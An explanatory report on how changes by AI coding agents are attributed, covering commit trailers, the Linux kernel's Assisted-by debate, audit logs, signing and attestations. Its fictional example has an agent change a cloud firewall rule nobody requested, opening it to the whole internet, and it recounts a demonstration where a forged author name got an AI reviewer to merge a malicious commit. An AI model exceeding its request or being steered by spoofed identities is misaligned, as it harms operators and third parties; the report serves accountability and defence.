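# Attributing actions to AI agents in shared software and infrastructure

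## What does it mean to attribute a change to an AI agent?

Attribution, in software, means tying a change to whoever or whatever made it. Version-control systems have recorded authors' names with changes for decades, and for most of that time a name belonged to a person or a simple script. AI agents have complicated this. An AI agent is a language model run inside a program that lets it use tools, for example to edit files or call a cloud service. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) counted 2.83 million code proposals by AI agents on GitHub, a widely used code-hosting site. When an agent's change breaks something, people who had no part in it have to work out what made it, on whose behalf and with what settings.

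Those people are often strangers to one another, because so much software and infrastructure is shared. A code repository holds a project's files and their history, and a package registry distributes finished versions to anyone who installs them. A build pipeline, usually unattended, turns source code into a program ready to run. A cloud account holds the servers, databases and network rules that the program depends on. A fault in one repository can pass through a registry and a pipeline into thousands of cloud accounts whose owners have never heard of the project.

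Changes to code mostly arrive as commits and pull requests. A commit is a recorded set of changes to files in a version-controlled project. GitHub's *Commits* says each one gets a unique ID that identifies the changes, when they were made and who made them. A pull request is a proposal to merge commits into a project. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the usual process: a contributor makes commits on a separate branch or copy, opens the request and discusses it with reviewers, after which it may be merged. Changes to a cloud account can skip these steps. A program sends a command, the cloud company carries it out at once, and an entry appears in a log.

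### The parties behind a change

*Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an agent as "a model plus a harness." The harness is the program around the model that supplies its instructions, gives it tools and carries out its actions. Claude Code and OpenCode are harnesses, and both can run models from several companies. An agent's configuration is everything that shapes how it behaves, including the model version, harness version, instructions, tools, permissions and memory. An agent run is one execution of the agent on one task, from start to finish.

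The requester is the person whose request the agent is carrying out. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys and configures the agent and controls its credentials. A developer running an agent on a laptop is both, while an employee using a company's agent is only the requester. The provider is the company that supplies the model or the agent product.

The harness belongs in this list because it changes often and out of users' sight. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, found that five open-source harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. An update can change an agent's tools without changing the model, and in one session they recorded, an update installed itself without any action by the user. Users who noticed worse results after an update tended to blame the model. How much the harness affects task success is less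 clear. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that swapping the harness changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one. But an investigator attributing an action needs the harness version even if the benchmark score stays the same, because the harness determines whether an agent asks before acting and whether it signs its work.

A single run can also involve more than one model. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes using agents to write machine-checked mathematics. In one part of the project, sessions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directed the work and assigned parts of it to other sessions, some running an older OpenAI model and others Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A given line from that part could sensibly be attributed to at least two sessions, the one that wrote it and the one that assigned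 the work.

The same difficulty arises in law. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law will need both "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a human principal, and "thick" identity, which distinguishes one AI agent from another. For a faulty commit, thin identity is enough to find somebody who can be held accountable, but an engineer looking for every other change made by the same misconfigured agent needs something closer to thick identity. In practice, that engineer needs less than the paper proposes, because they can search by run and configuration without deciding whether the agent is a lasting entity with goals.

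### One account name, many possible authors

Repositories and cloud logs mostly record accounts, and an account name can stand for any of these parties. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compared the documentation of four coding agents and found that they record authorship in opposite ways. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent appears as the author of its commits, with the person who assigned the task as co-author. Claude Code posts its replies to reviewers under the human's own account, and only a label in the text distinguishes them from the human's replies. Automations in Cursor, another coding product, run under the account of the user who configured them until a team takes ownership, and then under the team's shared service account, so the name on an agent's actions can change while the agent stays the same.

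A commit history can make agents' work look like people's, as it did in Lu and colleagues' project. Agents made all 2,778 commits in the library's history, but only 788 (28.4%) carried either an agent's account name or a trailer, a labelled line at the end of the commit message, naming an agent as co-author. The other 1,990 looked like human work because early sessions ran in developers' terminals and used the Git credentials already on the machine. Outsiders could not have learned the true figure from the history, and we know it only because Lu and colleagues published it. The project was unusual in having no human-written code, so the percentage may not hold for other repositories, but any agent on a developer's laptop can inherit credentials in the same way. OpenAI's Codex produces a similar result by design. Its commits appear under the developer's GitHub login, and fewer than 2% carry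 any marker, according to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026).

Changes made by older bots were much easier to attribute. Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside code a project relies on, works under its own name and follows rules that people wrote in advance. *Source*, part of the SLSA industry specification for securing the software supply chain, defines a "trusted robot" as automation that an organisation has authorised for explicitly defined contexts, and whose identity and code no one party can influence alone. It gives Dependabot as an example. Once an investigator knows that such a robot made a change, most of the work is done, because the investigator can read and rerun the rule that produced the change.

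An agent fits that definition badly. Its requester steers it in ordinary language, and a stranger can sometimes steer it too, through a web page or bug report it reads. Running it again may not reproduce what it did. When Liu and Han repeated runs with the same model, harness and tasks, the result flipped between pass and fail on 13% of hard programming tasks at the median. Even a complete record of the configuration therefore can't establish what happened in a particular run without a record of the run itself. *AgenTag* (2026) also contrasts openly labelled bots with coding agents that work through ordinary developer accounts. Codex works this way, but Copilot's cloud agent works under its own name.

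### Who logged in, who wrote it, who authorised it, who approved it?

People who ask "who made this change?" may want any of four answers, and much confusion about agents comes from mistaking one for another.

*Who logged in?* This question is about credentials, and it is the one best answered from logs. In the logs of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, each entry has an identity field that shows whether a request was made with the account's master credentials, a named user's credentials or temporary credentials for a role. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on for a while. A sample entry in AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* names a user, Alice, and the field would look the same if she had lent her key to an agent.

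A change may be written partly by a person and partly by an AI, or its authorship may be unknown. *Agent or Human?* (2026) describes a dispute over a pull request to an open-source media player. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor replied that AI had only completed lines of code as they were typed. The available evidence does not settle the dispute. Conversely, a pull request labeled as an agent's may contain commits that a person wrote.

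*Who authorised it?* An agent needs two kinds of permission. Somebody must give it credentials that allow a kind of action, and somebody must request a task that calls for that action. Delegation, the passing of authority from a person to an agent, can go wrong when the credentials permit far more than the request requires. A login record shows neither the request nor its limits. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) points out that knowing which software is making a request gives a service very little basis for deciding whether to allow it.

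*Who approved it?* Approval, if there is any, comes after the change exists and before it takes effect. Farrag and Saber argue that an approval on a pull request shows that someone with the authority to approve pressed the button, but not what that person understood. Reviewers skimmed code long before agents arrived, but now the approver may not be a person. Cursor sells a product that can approve pull requests it rates as low-risk, up to a threshold that a user sets in advance.

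Official statements about agents tend to cover only some of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says investigators should be able to tell which system was responsible and under whose authority it acted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for establishing "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation". Neither statement includes approval, which for shared code is often the last chance for anyone outside the operator's organisation to stop a bad change.

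### Hashes, signatures and attestations

Three basic tools turn up in almost every scheme for answering these questions.

A hash is a short string that a mathematical function computes from a file or any other data. Changing a single character of the input gives a completely different hash, and with a sound function nobody can in practice find two inputs with the same hash. Git, the most common version-control system, computes a commit's ID this way from the state of the files, the author's name, the time and the ID of the previous commit. Each ID therefore depends on the whole history before it, and removing an old commit changes the ID of every commit built on it. A matching hash proves that two people are looking at the same content, but not where that content came from. The committer's own machine fills in the author's name, and Git computes the hash without checking whether the name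 is true.

To create a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to compute a signature over some data. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that this private key signed exactly this data. Copilot's cloud agent has signed its commits since April 2026, and GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) presents the resulting "Verified" badge as evidence that the agent made the commit and that nobody tampered with it. Strictly, the signature shows only that something able to use the key signed the commit. Whether that was the agent depends on how well GitHub guards the key. A valid signature also doesn't show who asked for the change or whether the change is any good.

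An attestation is a signed statement about a piece of software, a process or a running system. It typically identifies its subject by hash, makes a claim about it and includes the signature of whoever is making the claim. In SLSA's scheme, for instance, the platform hosting a repository issues an attestation for each new revision, recording how and when it was created and which contributors were involved. The signature proves that the platform made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't prove that the statement is true. SLSA calls it a statement of fact from the platform's perspective, and a platform can identify the account that uploaded a commit but can't monitor the laptop on which a person or an agent wrote it.

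### A fictional example: Ana's library update

Ana is a software developer at a company that takes payments online. The company pays a provider for a hosted coding agent, which runs on the provider's servers. A team at the company has written the agent's standing instructions and given it a role in the company's cloud account. Ana asks the agent to update an open-source library, which the payment service depends on, to work with a newer database.

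The agent opens a pull request in the library's shared repository. A volunteer maintainer reads and merges it. The company's own tests still fail because the payment service cannot reach the new database, so in the same run the agent changes a firewall rule in the company's cloud account to let the traffic through. A week later, both changes prove faulty. The library loses database connections under heavy load, which crashes services at other companies, and the firewall rule admits traffic from the entire internet.

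In this story Ana is the requester and her employer is the operator. The configuration is partly the employer's doing and partly the provider's, since the provider chose the harness version. The four questions have different answers for the two changes:

| | Pull request | Firewall rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who logged in? | The provider's agent account on the code-hosting site | A role in the company's cloud account |
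| Who wrote it? | The agent, in Monday's run | The agent, in the same run |
| Who authorised it? | Ana asked for the update | The company's permissions allowed it; Ana never asked for it |
| Who approved it? | The maintainer | Nobody |

Now take an outsider, say an engineer at another company whose service crashed. The engineer can see the pull request and nothing else in the table. To understand the fault, and to judge what else might be affected, an outsider would need to know:

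- which agent run produced the commit, and whether anybody edited the code afterwards;
- which organisation operates the agent, and how to reach someone there who can stop it;
- what the requester asked for, and what the agent's permissions allowed beyond that;
- which model, harness version, instructions and tools were in use that Monday;
- what the agent read during the run, in case a stranger's text redirected it;
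- who approved the change, and whether that was a person;
- what else the same run changed, and which other projects received changes from the same configuration;
- who kept each of these records, and whether anyone could have altered them since.

Ana's name is not on the list. A reference that her employer could match to her request would serve the engineer just as well. Flanagan also warns that identifiers linking agents to their users could let services track a person across contexts.

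Some products already on sale provide part of what the engineer needs. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* describes commits by Copilot's cloud agent that carry a co-author line for the person who started the task and a link to the session log, which is open to people with access to the repository where the session ran. When a change crosses from one organisation to another, as Ana's does, the records are scattered. The code-hosting site has the pull request, the cloud company has the firewall entry, the provider has the run, and Ana's employer has the instructions and permissions. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split for harmful agents of every kind, in which the harmed party can see what the agent did but not the account behind it, while the provider can see the account but not what the agent did in the outside world.

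## What do commit labels and repository logs say about who made a change?

Every Git commit has an author field for whoever wrote the change and a committer field for whoever added it to the project's history. The two differ when, for instance, a maintainer applies a patch that a contributor emailed. Git copies both names and their email addresses from settings on the machine that creates the commit, and anyone using that machine can change those settings. GitHub uses these details to link a commit to a user's profile, so an attacker can make a commit look like somebody else's work, as Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) describe.

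With agents, a commit can carry a misleading name without any attacker. In *The Attribution Problem*, the developer kody-w (2026) describes a pull request to an open-source project called gastown. Claude Code wrote 338 lines of code, copied the repository, pushed a branch and opened the pull request, which the project merged in January 2026. Git recorded kody-w as the author, and GitHub listed kody-w as a contributor. The developer had written none of the code and learned of the merge weeks later, when someone mentioned it. The pull request's description included the line "Generated with Claude Code", but GitHub stores that description separately from the commits, so someone who downloads only the repository may never see it.

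### Sign-offs, co-authors and assistants

People can record more about a change in a commit's trailers. The oldest relevant one is Signed-off-by, which a person adds to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, from It's FOSS, explains that the certificate exists so that a human is accountable for every patch. A sign-off doesn't show who wrote the code, because a maintainer who passes on somebody else's patch adds one too.

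The Co-authored-by label credits additional authors, and several coding agents use it to name themselves or the person they worked for. The newer Assisted-by label records that a tool helped with a change without listing the tool as an author.

All three are plain text. Duffy (2026) points out in *co authored by is a lie* that any person, script or compromised package can add a line crediting Claude to a commit that Claude did not work on. Removing a label is just as easy before the commit reaches the shared repository. After that, editing the message changes the commit's ID, because the ID is a hash that covers the message. This gives little protection in projects that take patches by email, because the maintainer creates the commit and can edit the message while doing so.

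Labels can also be wrong by accident. Duffy's script adds trailers to every commit an agent makes on Duffy's machine, giving the agent's name, model and run ID. An early version identified the active agent from the most recently changed session file, so when Claude Code and Codex worked at the same time, it sometimes credited one with the other's commits. Duffy fixed this by having the script read the session ID that each agent makes available while it runs. The run ID also goes into the task's ticket, so a colleague can trace a task to its run and commits. This would help an honest team search its own history, though it wouldn't stop a forger.

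### A forged name and an AI reviewer

In April 2026, Manifold Security demonstrated the risk of software treating the author field as proof of identity. According to Duffy, its researchers used two Git configuration commands to put the name of a well-known figure in the industry on a malicious commit, without needing a stolen password. They then submitted the change to an automated GitHub review that used Claude, which approved and merged it.

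SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity*, a summary of reporting by The Register, says that the test workflow automatically approved requests from "recognized industry legends". The demonstration therefore doesn't show that Claude would approve bad code under a famous name without an instruction to favour famous names. The mistake was to write a rule about people and let the reviewer apply it to a text field. According to Manifold, a human reviewer might at least have questioned an unusual change, whereas forged credentials can fool a model every time.

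Better evidence of identity was available from the code-hosting site, which records the account that opened a pull request. Opening one requires logging in, and changing Git's settings doesn't alter the recorded account. A thief or an agent could still be using a person's login, but an attacker would at least need access to the account. Projects can also require signed commits, which the next section covers.

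### The Linux kernel's rule

The Linux kernel has a written policy for labelling AI help. A July 2025 proposal, *Add AI coding assistant configuration to Linux kernel*, would have had AI tools identify themselves with a Co-developed-by trailer. The adopted policy uses Assisted-by instead. Linus Torvalds merged it on 10 February 2026, according to the history log of the policy file, *coding-assistants.rst*.

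The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* gives the format as the agent's name, a colon and the model version, followed by any specialised analysis tools. Its example is:

`Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`

The last two words name programs that analyse code. Contributors should leave out ordinary tools such as editors and compilers.

The policy forbids agents to add Signed-off-by lines, on the grounds that only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it meets the licensing requirements, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. The project therefore has a named person to ask if the code proves faulty, no matter how much of it a model wrote.

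Git doesn't enforce these rules, so an agent that can run commands can add a person's sign-off, and a contributor can leave out the Assisted-by line. Even an accurate Assisted-by line describes only part of the configuration, because it has no field for the harness version or the instructions, and it doesn't identify the run.

### The dispute over naming models

Less than five months after the policy took effect, kernel developers were arguing about whether the tag should keep model names. On 1 July 2026 Christian Brauner proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", which would record that someone had used a large language model but not which one. He argued in the patch that naming models gives proprietary software companies free advertising "while adding little or no useful information" (later reposted in Corbet, 2026, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*).

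Someone replying to Brauner suggested two uses for the model names. The project could find commits that a model might have tainted if a copyright ruling went against it, or search for a model's commits if it proved prone to a certain kind of security flaw. The writer would not guess whether either use would matter in practice. The second is close to what an engineer needs after finding one bad change and having to look for others by the same agent. Brauner's shorter tag would make that search impossible.

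Brauner himself would have gone further and dropped the kernel-wide rule, letting each subsystem, a part of the kernel with its own maintainers, set its own requirements. He also cited a policy he had persuaded systemd, another widely used Linux project, to adopt. The policy treats AI tools like any other tool and forbids contributors from crediting them as authors or co-authors. Maiolino (2026), replying in the same thread, called the policy "very reasonable".

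The next day Jeff Layton proposed deleting the requirement in a patch titled *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*. He argued that not everyone followed it, that it advertised proprietary products and that nobody had said clearly what the information was for. His patch would also have removed a warning that omitting the tag might impede a contribution's acceptance. Pinchart (2026) replied that another kernel document still asked contributors to disclose their use of code-generating tools, so they would still have had to disclose it without the tag.

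Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, opposed Layton's patch. He answered that the project should get more people to follow the rule, and that contributors worried about advertising could make up a name (exchange quoted in Stoakes 2026, reply of 2 July). He wanted only a signal that someone had used a model, so that he could review the patch accordingly, and he said the tag was already useful for many patches in his subsystems. Another reviewer in the thread also used the disclosure to decide how to review a patch and how much priority to give it, but needed only a readable note with the patch, not a tag.

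Much of the disagreement arises because a reviewer needs to know about AI help once, before the merge, while an investigator may need to know years later. Pinchart wanted contributors to put the information in a covering note or in the part of an emailed patch that Git discards. He pointed out that Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers, requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids them to list an AI as co-author or use an assisted-by trailer. These arrangements work well enough for reviewers, but an investigator who has only the commit history has no record of the AI help to search for.

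Other developers wanted the tag to describe how someone had used the model. Their suggested entries ranged from "generate some test cases" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Pinchart supported replacing the model's name with such a note, in a message that Stoakes answered on 7 July. Theodore Ts'o's reason for making the name optional was that some developers may be using unreleased products whose names are not public (quoted in Carvalho Chehab, 2026).

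A maintainer of the kernel's networking code had written a script that strips the tags from patches, to keep that part of the history "ads-free". The most damaging criticism was that the tags depend on developers' honesty. The same maintainer argued that the tag is most needed on patches from inexperienced developers who simply trust a model's output, but that these developers tend to leave it off out of shame or because they want full credit. Another objection was that a maintainer who suspects undisclosed AI use can't prove it, so the rule penalises people who admit to it.

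Neither message gives figures, but if they are right, a missing tag on a kernel commit is almost no evidence that a person wrote the code. The presence of a tag is stronger evidence that a model helped, since contributors gain little by falsely claiming that one did. Counting tags would still give a poor estimate of how much AI-written code the kernel contains.

By late July the discussion had moved towards Brauner's shorter tag, but the matter was not settled. Stoakes's message of 22 July quotes Jonathan Corbet, who manages the kernel's documentation, as saying he could apply the patch "if that's truly the consensus". Later that day Corbet reposted the patch and said he was still nervous, because he did not think it was his role to set such policy. He asked whether the technical advisory board that had produced the original document agreed, and whether the shorter tag would persuade the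 maintainer who strips tags to stop. Two more developers endorsed the patch over the next two days. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested a later extension that would list uses such as design, code generation and tests. Corbet had not applied the patch by about 24 July, so the February format, which includes the model version, was still the rule.

### What four commercial agents record

The kernel's rule depends on what contributors choose to type, whereas commercial agents can label their work automatically. To compare four such agents, Farrag and Saber archived 121 documents, 107 of them distinct, as they stood in August 2026. These include the agents' own documentation, GitHub's pages on the controls that apply to the agents' work, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. For each of nine steps, from assigning a task to deploying the result, Farrag and Saber noted who may act, under whose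 name the action appears and what record remains. They also covered duties to check the work, as well as the terms of service, which a later section discusses.

| Agent | Name on its commits | What else its documentation describes |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | The agent as author, the person who assigned the task as co-author | A signature and a link to the session log |
| Devin | The Devin bot | Comments that a user writes through Devin's review page appear under the user's own GitHub identity |
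| Cursor | Not stated whether the person or the agent is the author | A signature from Cursor on every commit by its cloud agents |
| Claude Code | A co-author trailer naming the model in use | Settings that remove the attribution |

Each company has picked its own default for labeling commits, and the co-author can be a person in one product and a model in another. An outsider who learned to read one product's commits would therefore misread another's. There is no standard for these labels. GitHub's pages on attribution trailers don't mention AI, and Git's documentation explains how trailers work but doesn't define one for agents.

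Claude Code is the only tool for which the study reports a way to turn attribution off. Its documentation lists three settings that together remove all attribution. A company may have reasons for using them other than concealment. Kubernetes contributors, for example, would have to turn off the co-author line to comply with the project's rules. But once a user removes the label, the commit looks the same as one made without AI help.

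### GitHub's audit log

GitHub also keeps an audit log for each organisation that hosts code there, and its entries don't depend on what anyone types in a commit message. Farrag and Saber found that the documentation for many kinds of entry lists a field called `actor_is_agent`, which shows whether an AI agent performed the action. A second field, `agent_session_id`, links an entry to the agent session that produced it.

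The session ID is the much more useful of the two fields for an investigator because it leads to a particular run, but GitHub lists it only for opening a pull request. The collected pages don't define a third field, `actor_is_bot`, so a reader can't tell which programs GitHub counts as bots. It is also unclear from the documents whether the agent flag would appear when a Cursor automation acts through a team's shared service account.

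The log's documented fields for a submitted review also don't include whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented. GitHub shows approvals on the pull request itself, which makes the omission less serious, but someone working from an export of the log would have to check each pull request for them.

These records last for very different lengths of time:

| Record | Documented lifetime |
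|---|---|
| Commit, pull request or merge | No stated expiry |
| Submitted review, in the organisation's audit log | 180 days |
| Automated workflow run still waiting for approval | 30 days |
| Git events, in the organisation's audit log | 7 days |

Git events are some of the most valuable evidence of who made a change, but they are kept for the shortest time. They include pushes, which show which account uploaded a commit, whatever name the commit carries. The commit's author field lasts indefinitely, but anyone can forge it. Only GitHub Enterprise Cloud customers can get Git events, and only through an API. An organisation that doesn't export them every week will have lost them by the time it investigates most faults that are slow to appear.

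Durable records can also conflict. Cursor sells a merge queue, a service that tests pull requests and merges them in order. In some configurations, GitHub may show a pull request as closed when Cursor's records show it as merged. An investigator who looked only at GitHub could conclude that the project rejected a change that is in fact running.

### Documentation is not practice

Farrag and Saber say they studied what companies publish, not what their customers do. Their study can't show how many teams have switched off Claude Code's trailer, or whether the agent flag appears in the log every time an agent acts. Practice can differ widely from published policy. The kernel's written policy, for example, calls for a tag that at least one maintainer's script removes.

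Claims that something is undocumented need particular care. Farrag and Saber first made eight such claims, and other readers refuted five of them after searching the pages again. A second reader checked only 44 of the 116 entries in their full comparison. The study also leaves out OpenAI's Codex, Google's Jules and Amazon's Kiro. Product pages change quickly, too. Sixteen days after the collection date, GitHub announced that administrators could let Copilot's code review count as an approval. The table of agents above is best read as a guide to where to look in each product, and anyone relying on it should check the current settings.

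### Ana's pull request

In the fictional example of Ana's library update, suppose that the hosted agent labels its commits as Copilot's does, and that the library's volunteers keep their code on GitHub. The records would then look like this:

| Record | What it contains | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The agent's name | Text supplied by the agent's software |
| Co-authored-by | Ana | Text supplied by the agent's software |
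| Signed-off-by | Nothing, unless the library requires it | Text, which Ana should add herself |
| Assisted-by | Nothing, unless the library has a rule like the kernel's | Text, giving the agent and model version |
| Account that opened the pull request | The provider's agent account | A login |
| Account that merged it | The volunteer maintainer's | A login |
| Audit log | An agent flag and a session ID | GitHub |

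The engineer whose service crashed could see everything in this table except the audit log, which only the owners of the library's GitHub organisation can open. Even the owners would need the provider's help to trace the session ID to the agent's instructions and permissions that Monday. They might already be too late to confirm which account pushed the commit, because the fault came to light a week after the change.

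The public record would include Ana's name, which the engineer doesn't particularly need, but not the name of her employer, which operates the agent and could stop it. Her email address in the co-author line might reveal the company, unless she used a personal one. The firewall rule that the agent changed in the same run would not appear in any of these records, because that change never went through Git.

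If Ana had run Claude Code on her laptop instead, the author field would probably contain her name, and the pull request could come from her account, as it did for kody-w. The model's name would appear only in the co-author trailer. If her employer had turned that trailer off, the engineer would see an ordinary contribution by a developer called Ana.

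## How can a signature bind a change to the agent that made it?

Most of the names on Ana's pull request are text that the agent's software entered, and anyone could enter the same text. A signature is much harder to fake because making one requires a private key, but it only ties a change to that key. Whether the key identifies a developer, a company or a single agent run depends on who could use it when the change was signed, which varies greatly between today's signing methods.

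### Signing with a stored key

In the older method, a developer or company keeps the same key for months or years. Atlassian's *Strengthen code security with signed commits* describes this method for Bitbucket, a code-hosting site. The developer creates a pair of keys and adds the public one to their account. Git then signs each commit with the private key, and Bitbucket labels the commit "Verified" if the signature is valid. The signature covers the commit's message and author field as well as its files, so nobody can change a trailer in the message afterwards without invalidating the signature.

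Companies that run agents on their own servers can sign the agents' commits themselves. According to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*, Cursor's cloud agents sign every commit with a key protected by a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key. The page says the resulting badge confirms that the commit "came from Cursor", which is accurate. Cursor's *Security overview* says the signatures make agents' changes "attributable", but the signatures attribute them only to Cursor. Neither page mentions a separate signing key for each run or customer, so the signature alone wouldn't distinguish Ana's employer from any other customer.

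GitHub says Copilot's cloud agent could not work in repositories that require signed commits until it began signing its commits in April 2026. A project with that rule can expect every commit to come from a known key, but it can't assume that a person made it.

An agent on a developer's laptop may be able to use the developer's key. If Git signs automatically and the key is unlocked, the agent's commits will carry the developer's name and a "Verified" badge, even if the developer hasn't read them. In kody-w's case, such a signature would have made the misleading author field look more trustworthy.

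### Signing with a workload identity

A stored key is also a burden to protect. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* points out that if a thief gets the key, everything it ever signed becomes suspect, and suggests that this burden is why most teams don't sign at all. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes the stored key. It relies on a workload identity, a short-lived credential that a platform issues to a running program. To sign a commit this way:

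1. The platform gives the program a token, a short signed statement of what is running, such as a particular workflow in a particular repository.
2. The program creates a new pair of keys and sends the public one, with the token, to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new key to the identity in the token. The certificate is valid for minutes.
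4. The program signs the commit and throws the private key away.
5. The program sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, a public record that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone quietly alter old ones.

Red Hat's example signs a file describing an agent, but a tool called gitsign does much the same for Git commits.

The log lets people check a signature years after its certificate has expired. The log entry shows when the signature arrived, so a checker can confirm that the certificate was valid then. An organisation can also watch the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make. It can't monitor an ordinary stored key this way, because a thief can sign things privately and publish them later.

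The first step matters most for tracing an agent because the certificate can't be more specific than the token. If the token identifies only a company's build pipeline, so will the signature.

### Cursor's five-minute run tokens

Cursor now issues tokens that are specific enough. They first appeared in its documentation in August 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). As Cursor's *OIDC tokens* explains, a program on the agent's machine requests a token through a socket (a local connection point) and specifies the service the token is for. Cursor fills in the identity, signs the token and sends it back. The token expires after five minutes.

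Each token includes an ID for the agent and a stable ID for its owner, which may be a user or a team's service account. When Cursor knows them, it adds the team, the repositories, the branch, the current turn and how the agent was started, for instance from Slack or by an automation. This is far more information than the commit labels contain, and it comes from Cursor rather than from text the agent wrote. The token can also name the environment the run used, but it doesn't include the model, the harness version or the instructions.

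The agent uses these tokens to log in to services, not to sign code. It presents one to a cloud provider or an internal service, which checks Cursor's signature on the token and decides what to allow. Cursor has a signature that ties a commit to the company and a token that identifies a run, but its documentation doesn't describe any way to link the two.

Sigstore could join them, since its first step needs this kind of token, but Fulcio would have to accept Cursor as an issuer. A cruder method would use the token's nonce, a free-form field meant to prevent token reuse. An operator could have the agent put the commit's hash there and keep the token. The token would then be Cursor's signed statement that something on that run's machine had presented that hash. Cursor doesn't document this use, and anyone checking the token later would still need Cursor's public key from that time.

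AWS also can't use all of the token's detail when deciding who may take on a role. Its rules can match only two of the token's fields, the intended service and the subject. The subject can name the owner, team, organisation or environment, but not the run. If Ana's employer used Cursor, AWS could restrict the firewall role to her team's agents but not to Monday's run.

Anthropic issues comparable tokens for Claude. They last up to ten minutes, and nobody can revoke one early. Claude reuses a token for many requests to the same service, so a token's ID doesn't identify a single action. For Claude Code sessions on a customer's own machines, services can check tokens against keys that Anthropic publishes.

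### in-toto statements and SLSA provenance

A signed commit can't include facts that arise after it exists, such as who approved it, and it has no standard place for details of the run. Attestations can hold both. The usual format is the in-toto statement, which has four parts:

- a marker that identifies the format and its version;
- the subject, which is the thing described, with its hash;
- the predicate type, which tells software how to read what follows;
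- the predicate, which contains the claims themselves.

A DSSE envelope holds the statement and its signature. To verify a commit, a checker computes its hash, compares the hash with the statement's subject, and then checks the signature.

Whoever checks a signature still has to decide whether to believe the signer. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) recommends making that decision before checking the signature, and trusting the signer less in future if a claim turns out to be false. This works well for a hosting site or a large provider, which signs many statements and has a reputation to lose, but poorly for an unknown contributor who signs once.

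SLSA builds on in-toto. Its older build track deals with how a build service turned source code into a package. Version 1.2, the current one, added a source track for how the code itself came about, as SLSA (2025) announced in November of that year. The source track has four levels:

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | The project uses version control |
| 2 | The hosting platform preserves the history and issues provenance for each new revision |
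| 3 | The platform continuously enforces the project's own rules, such as required tests |
| 4 | Two trusted persons agree to every change |

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the project has authorised, so an agent can't be one. When an agent uploads a change under its own name, two people must review it, unless the project has given the agent a standing exception as a trusted robot. Ana's pull request wouldn't meet this requirement, because only one volunteer reviewed it. But the strictest level is easier to meet when the agent's involvement is hidden. If a maintainer's agent uploads a change through the maintainer's login, the platform will treat the change as the maintainer's, and only one other person will need to review it.

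The source track's support for attribution is also less finished than its levels. SLSA standardises a summary attestation, which gives the level that a revision meets, but leaves the format of the underlying provenance to each platform. Its list of examples includes an attestation for the people and programs involved in a revision, but the type is still marked "TBD". An outsider can therefore use one program to check levels on every platform, but would have to learn each platform's format to find out who uploaded a change.

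### An attestation for Ana's pull request

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a predicate for work that agents do. Both work at JFrog, a company that sells software for storing and distributing packages. A shortened statement for Ana's pull request, using their fields and invented values, might look like this:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `_type` | in-toto Statement, version 1 | Identifies the format |
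| `subject.uri` | The commit's address in the library's repository | Shows where to find the change |
| `subject.digest` | Git commit 7f3a91c… | Ties the statement to this exact commit |
| `predicateType` | Agentic process evidence, version 0.1 | Shows how to read the fields below |
| `createdBy` | The provider's supervising program | Names what wrote the statement |
| `providers` | Harness name and version, model requested, model used | Describes part of the configuration |
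| `sessionsLogs` | Address and hash of Monday's session log | Identifies the run |
| `contextArtifacts` | Address and hash of the employer's standing instructions | Fixes which version applied |
| `custom.requirements` | Ticket: "Support the new database" | Records what Ana asked for |
| `owner` | A work email address at Ana's employer | Gives someone to contact |
| `result` | COMPLETED | Shows how the work ended |
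| `startTimestamp`, `endTimestamp` | Monday, 10:02 to 10:41 | Shows when it happened |

This statement would give the engineer whose service crashed most of the information missing from the public pull request. Kainan and Hershman's format requires the harness version and makes the model optional, the reverse of the Linux kernel's tag. The format also distinguishes the model requested from the one that responded, since these can differ.

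Ana's employer wouldn't have to publish the session log or the instructions. It could publish only their hashes and later give the files to an investigator, who could use the hashes to confirm that nobody had changed them. The investigator can't check files that somebody has deleted. Cursor users, for example, can delete a transcript whenever they like, and the hash then proves only that some file once existed. The `owner` field gives less privacy because it requires a person's login or email address.

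Someone also has to store the statement where the engineer can find it. It can't go inside the commit because it includes the commit's hash, which doesn't exist until the commit is made. Kainan and Hershman propose keeping the statement in a registry and having a separate gate check it before the software goes into use. They describe the design but report no results from a working system, so the format's usefulness in an investigation is untested.

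### Line-level records

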